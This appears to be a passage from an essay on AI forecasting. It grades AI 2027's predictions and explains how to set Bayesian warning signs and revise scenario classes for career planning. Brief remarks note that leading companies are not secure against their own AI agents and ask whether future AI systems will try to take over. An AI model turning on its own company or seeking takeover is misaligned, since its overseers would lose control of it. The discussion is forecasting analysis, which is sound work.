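The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and averaging by category keeps these from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

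In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because the update dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmark results in mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. The new range is also about the same as February's simple average and median. The update found more failed predictions in the story's account of mid-2026. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies weren't secure against their own AI agents.

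The grading is unusually open, but the authors are grading their own work, and a single number for pace assumes that events are following the scenario's sequence at a different speed. Nor does that number show whether the AI systems of 2028 will try to take over, which is what most readers want to know. The record so far supports giving some weight to AI 2027's timeline, but it has barely tested the scenario's account of how things end.

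Kokotajlo wrote an earlier year-by-year story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, thought that someone who didn't check the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That is impressive, though people remember the story partly because it did well. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the approach of superintelligence and marks at least one important claim wrong. Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to give American companies a durable lead, but Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The scorecard leaves open his claims about AGI and a government project by 2027 or 2028 because their deadlines haven't passed.

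Forecasters who gave probabilities have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas AI 2027 overestimated it. Todd's review found that forecasters had underestimated recent progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating it substantially. But the direction of the error depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best result was 81%. The same respondents forecast only about half of the leading AI companies' actual revenue. The biologist could reasonably expect a pace somewhere between AI 2027's and the experts', and should be wary of general claims based on one benchmark.

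### Setting warning signs in advance

After the fact, people can find support for almost any scenario in the news. A planner avoids this by writing down what she will look for, by when, and what she will do if she sees it.

A useful warning sign has to be much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose the biologist puts the probability of fast arrival at 40%, so she is learning general skills. She picks a sign that she thinks has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of next year if AI is arriving fast, and a 20% chance otherwise. If it appears, her probability of fast arrival rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%, which is above 43%, so she should move to early-arrival work. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%, which is below 29%, so she should build the institution.

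A company's announcement that its new model is its best yet would be useless by comparison. If she gives the announcement a 90% chance under fast arrival and an 85% chance otherwise, her probability of fast arrival becomes 41% if the company makes it and 31% if it doesn't, and she stays where she is in both cases.

She can also calculate the value of the good sign. If she loses nothing by waiting, acting on the sign raises her expected value from 5.25 to about 6.0, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.75 points to keep both moves open until the sign appears or the date passes. This is a stronger argument for flexible choices than the transport workshops provide, but it fails if the sign comes too late. For example, an institution that needs three years can't wait for evidence that arrives six months before the decisions.

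The AI Futures Project's model can be checked at intermediate dates. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast, a speed-up of 2. In his simple version of the model, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and companies could do without human programmers once the speed-up reaches about 20. The speed-up should then be about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, reaching 20 around May 2028. If it is still 2 in summer 2027, something in the model is wrong, and the biologist will know almost a year before the model's main prediction falls due.

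She also has to specify who does the measuring. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff found an average speed-up of 4 times, while a METR study found one of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A warning sign set at "programmers work twice as fast" would have been triggered by the survey but not by the METR study.

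Single thresholds are easy to set too low or too high, so it helps to use pairs. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five areas, including video games and mathematics. It gives AI systems about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI systems should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Success on all ten would be a strong sign that the probabilities were too low, and success on none would be a strong sign that they were too high.

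### When to redraw the classes

Warning signs help a planner judge which class of scenario she is probably in. Sometimes events show that the classes are no longer useful. Greenblatt's Plan C, for instance, depends on a leading company having two to nine months of lead to spend on safety. If the real lead is under two months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in February, hardly any company could carry out Plan C, and someone using his plans should ask what several nearly equal companies could do together.

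The classes also stop helping when one of them has nearly all the probability. Some guides to scenario planning recommend scenarios of roughly similar likelihood, so 25%, 35% and 40% would be fine but 1%, 10% and 89% would not. If the biologist later gave fast arrival 89%, she would learn from her three columns only that she should do early-arrival work. She would learn more by splitting the fast-arrival column, perhaps by whether alignment is easy or hard, since that could still change which job she takes. She might merge the other two to keep the table small, but she shouldn't drop a 1% class just because it is unlikely if the stakes in it are very high.

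A change in a person's options can be enough reason to revise her scenario classes. Once she has accepted a job, how it compares with the others matters less, and she may need classes that help her choose projects within it.

She should avoid redrawing her taxonomy after every surprise, because if she always adjusts it to fit the latest news, it can never be wrong. Reviewing it once a year, and whenever something happens that fits none of her classes, is probably enough. At each review she can score the old classes, including her old predictions, before replacing them. She can then keep both sets of scores for a while to tell whether a better result came from better foresight or from a new list of questions.
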